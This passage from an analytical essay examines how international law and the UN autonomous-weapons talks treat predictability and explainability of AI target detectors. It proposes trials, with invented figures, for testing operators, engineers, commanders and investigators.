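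The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the launcher detector. Civilian users have to wait for its protection. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have tried to write a standard for weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The launcher detector is not such a weapon as long as a person decides whether to attack, and neither is Maven as the Pentagon describes its use.

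The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft that a group of government experts produced in December 2025, would prohibit using an autonomous weapon whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. The people responsible for using an autonomous weapon would have to be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, partly by restricting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

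The draft also recommended testing and training so that operators and commanders understood the weapon's capabilities and limits. It called for measures against automation bias and for "understandable human-machine interfaces". It did not use the words "predictable" or "explainable".

By the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair had added both words to paragraph 40C, along with "reliable" and "traceable". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, records the argument over these terms. Mexico and Spain wanted to keep them, and Spain called them cornerstones of compliance with the law. Ukraine said any responsible user would want a predictable and reliable weapon anyway.

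Other delegations asked how predictable a weapon had to be. Australia, France, Singapore and Japan wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia explained that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. The qualifier is sensible because no weapon is perfectly predictable, but it doesn't specify how much predictability is enough.

The United Kingdom was the most specific about the observer. It proposed that a system's performance, behaviour and outputs should be explainable to those who make decisions about its development and use. This covers engineers, buyers and commanders, but the UK didn't specify what each of them should be able to do with an explanation.

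Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped all four terms and that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. According to IANS, The Washington Post reported that the two delegations also removed a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The Post relied on documents and on three people familiar with the closed discussions. Neither government responded to its questions.

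The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on 5 September, before the text was public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The following week, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report at a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described risk-reduction measures based on a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances can be understood".

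That is the chair's summary, and the report's wording may differ. If the report also uses "can be understood", it is weaker than the December draft, under which states should ensure that capabilities and effects "are understood". A state could meet the weaker version by showing that at least one person could understand the weapon.

The deletions may matter less than they seem to. In the debate on paragraph 40C, a delegate from Utrecht University argued that other paragraphs already contained most of its substance. A ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate is a requirement for predictability, and a requirement that people understand a weapon's effects covers much of explainability. Traceability was the exception, so the delegate proposed adding that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. Investigators would lose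 the most if the final text doesn't call for such records.

The review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. It gave the experts two more years, until late 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews reports. Some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the mandate uses "develop". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once.

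In the meantime, existing law applies. Before joining the consensus in September, Turkey stated for the record that the experts' text creates no new obligations and sets no standard of human control beyond that law, according to a United Nations transcript of the last day. On this reading, what a commander has to understand about a weapon still depends on the law of armed conflict.

### What the law asks of a commander

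Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out in detail the three duties that matter most. The United States and Turkey have not joined the protocol, although the United States accepts the basic principles as binding.

- Distinction: he may attack only military targets, so he must not attack a crane truck that is doing civilian work.
- Proportionality: he must not attack a real launcher if he expects harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates.
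- Precautions: he must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to reduce harm to civilians, and he must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

The protocol identifies the observer more clearly than most AI policies do, because it addresses the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An engineer's understanding of the detector therefore can't replace the commander's. The law also sets a kind of minimum standard for that understanding. In the Galić case (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, would have expected.

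During the September talks, the ICRC argued that these duties don't necessarily require direct control over the weapon. According to another United Nations transcript, the ICRC said that users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Singapore added that the legal standard is forward-looking and doesn't require perfect prediction. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody can meaningfully intervene.

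### Does the commander have to know why?

Suppose the launcher detector proposes a truck as a target and the commander has ten minutes to decide. On one view, he hasn't done everything feasible to verify the target unless he knows why the detector proposed it. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued similarly during the talks that adequately understanding a system's effects depends partly on explainability.

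A reason does give him something to check. If he learns that the label depended on a tube, he can ask for a closer view of the tube.

But commanders have long acted on radar readings and informants' reports without being able to explain how a radar processes its signals or why an informant is usually right. The duty to verify concerns the target. "Why was this truck proposed?" can mean "What shows that it is a launcher?" or "What made the network produce 0.87?", and only the first question is about the truck. A commander could answer that question by sending the drone for a second pass, without any explanation of the detector's output. If the network had responded to a shadow, even a complete account of its calculation would not show whether the truck was a launcher.

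A strict reading of this view would also rule out every weapon that selects its own targets after a person activates it, because nobody sees the reason for a strike before it happens. Some people would welcome that. But the ICRC's account of existing duties, which requires control over a weapon's effects, doesn't rule out all such weapons.

The opposite view is that tested predictability and training are enough for operators and commanders, while engineers and investigators need explanations. The law is about expected effects, which tests can measure. Explanations often fail to help people reject wrong advice, and an air-defence crew has no time to read them.

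A test result covers too little to fully support this view. In a hypothetical example, testers collect 1,000 "rocket launcher" labels and find that 900 are right.

| Where the vehicle was | Labels | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 800 | 776 | 97% |
| Near building sites | 200 | 124 | 62% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A commander who knows only the 90% figure will trust the detector far too much near a building site. The testers can warn him only if they scored those cases separately. An engineer can help the commander indirectly by explaining to the testers that the network responds to long shapes on truck beds, which makes them more likely to separate those cases.

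Tests also can't cover tactics the enemy invents after the testing is done. If launcher crews start hiding their tubes under tarpaulins, the existing test results can't show whether the detector will still find the launchers. A commander who learned in training that the detector depends on a visible tube can guess that it will miss them. He needs a short, accurate fact about what the system relies on, and he can learn it before the mission.

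The detector's high average accuracy also doesn't excuse him from checking a particular truck when he feasibly can, because even in open desert three labels in 100 are wrong. A second pass is feasible if it is safe and takes three minutes.

The case for tests and training is therefore stronger, provided that the commander also knows what the system depends on and looks at evidence about each target when he has time. Against incoming missiles he may have only seconds, so avoiding mistakes depends almost entirely on tests and strict limits on use. The Patriot shootdowns showed that those tests must match the actual air traffic. When software nominates trucks as targets and people review them, the reviewers have less excuse for relying on the system's average performance.

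### Can an explanation shift the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame, even if she had little control over what happened. Elish compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, because taking the blame protects the technology and its makers.

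Explanations could make it easier to blame the operator for a system's mistakes. Suppose a detector mislabels a crane truck, and the console shows "tube partly hidden" beside the label. The operator is watching three other feeds and passes the detection on to her commander. An investigator might have blamed the detector if the note hadn't been there, but now the manufacturer can cite the note as a warning to her. The more explanations a system gives, the more warnings the manufacturer can cite.

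The objection has some basis in law. A court may ask whether someone made reasonable use of the information available, and each explanation on the screen adds to that information.

Removing explanations would not protect the operator, though. The December draft says that states and individuals always remain responsible for their decisions because they cannot transfer responsibility to machines. An operator with no explanation could still take the blame for a wrong label, and would have had even less chance of spotting the error.

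The word "reasonable" can protect her if the record includes her circumstances. A log should record how long the note was on her screen, how many vehicles were waiting, and whether her orders allowed her to reject the label or delay. Trial results would also help. If trained operators under the same workload miss such a note 40% of the time (an invented figure), her mistake was a predictable result of the display and the pace of work, and the people who approved both should have to answer for it.

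A trial can also show when a commander has gone beyond what the evidence supports. If operators passed when reviewing 40 vehicles an hour and he orders them to review 60, their pass no longer counts in his favour. In the debate on paragraph 40C, a legal adviser speaking for the group IHLYI told delegates that people who design, program or test a weapon might also be individually responsible for violations.

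### A requirement that people can test

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for explainability in all military systems, and for speed and scale that stay "within the cognitive capacities of users". The second demand is unusual because it takes workload into account. To enforce it, somebody has to specify which users it covers, how many vehicles an hour they can be expected to handle, and how many mistakes are acceptable.

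The trial should test the operator and the detector together, because separate tests would not reveal whether they make the same mistakes. In a hypothetical example, 5% of the detector's "rocket launcher" labels are wrong, and an operator working alone recognises 90% of vehicles that aren't launchers. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.5% of the labels would be errors that she missed. But low sun may lead both to misidentify the same vehicles. If she catches only half of the detector's errors, the figure rises to 2.5%.

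A requirement for the operator might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Observer | 50 operators, chosen at random from those who have passed the standard course |
| Task | Pass on each "rocket launcher" label, reject it or request a second pass; report any school, clinic or crowd in view |
| Conditions | Desert, farmland, building sites and snow, using images that played no part in training |
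| Workload | 40 vehicles an hour for three hours, with two other video feeds running |
| Time available | 90 seconds per vehicle, including the time to read any explanation |
| Pass mark | The operators stop at least 279 of 300 wrong labels, pass on at least 95% of right ones and report at least 95% of the schools, clinics and crowds |

Each operator sees 120 labels, so the group sees 6,000, of which 300 (5%) are wrong. A request for a second pass counts as stopping a wrong label but not as passing on a right one, so operators can't succeed by always requesting a second pass.

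The aim is for operators to stop at least 90% of wrong labels. With a pass mark of 270 out of 300, operators who fell slightly short of 90% would often pass by luck. With a pass mark of 279, operators who stopped exactly 90% on average would pass less than one time in 20. This calculation assumes that the judgements are independent. In practice, operators will tend to miss the same difficult images, so a real trial would need a larger margin or more images.

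Each operator sees about six wrong labels, which is too few to judge her individually. An operator who stops 90% of wrong labels in the long run would still miss two or more out of six about one time in nine. The ministry needs a longer trial if it wants to certify individuals or find out whether the night shift does worse.

The requirement also has to state how common wrong labels will be in the field. Suppose the operators stop 90% of wrong labels and pass on 95% of right ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 labels in the trial area and in an area where launchers are so rare that only 26% of the labels are right.

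| | Trial area | Area with few launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 950 | 260 |
| Wrong labels | 50 | 740 |
| Right labels passed on | About 903 | 247 |
| Wrong labels passed on | 5 | 74 |
| Share of passed labels that are wrong | 0.6% | 23% |

With the same skill, about one in 180 of the targets sent to the commander is wrong in the trial area, compared with nearly one in four in the other area. The limits on use should therefore include how rare launchers can become before the results stop applying.

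The other observers need their own tests, because explanations help them with different tasks. These figures are also invented.

| Observer | Task | Time | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Find out what a deliberately faulty copy of the detector relies on, such as sand | Two days per copy | 9 of 10 copies |
| Commander | Read a mission description and the test results, and decide whether operators may use the detector | Ten minutes per mission | 18 of 20 missions |
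| Investigator | Reconstruct from stored records what an operator saw, and for how long | One day per case | 20 of 20 cases |

The engineer's test shows whether his tools for explaining the network can find a real fault. Testers would agree beforehand on the right answers to the commander's missions, some of which should involve snow or rare launchers. The investigator's pass mark is the strictest because nobody can recover a missing record after an accident.

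If the operators fail, the ministry can slow the work, restrict where they use the detector, improve the display or lengthen the course, and then repeat the trial with new images. It should also run the trial without the written explanation, and drop the explanation if operators do just as well.

A pass shows that operators can tell which labels to trust and can notice a school on the road, but not that an attack would be proportionate. To judge that, the commander himself has to weigh the value of destroying a particular launcher against the harm a strike would do to the people near it.
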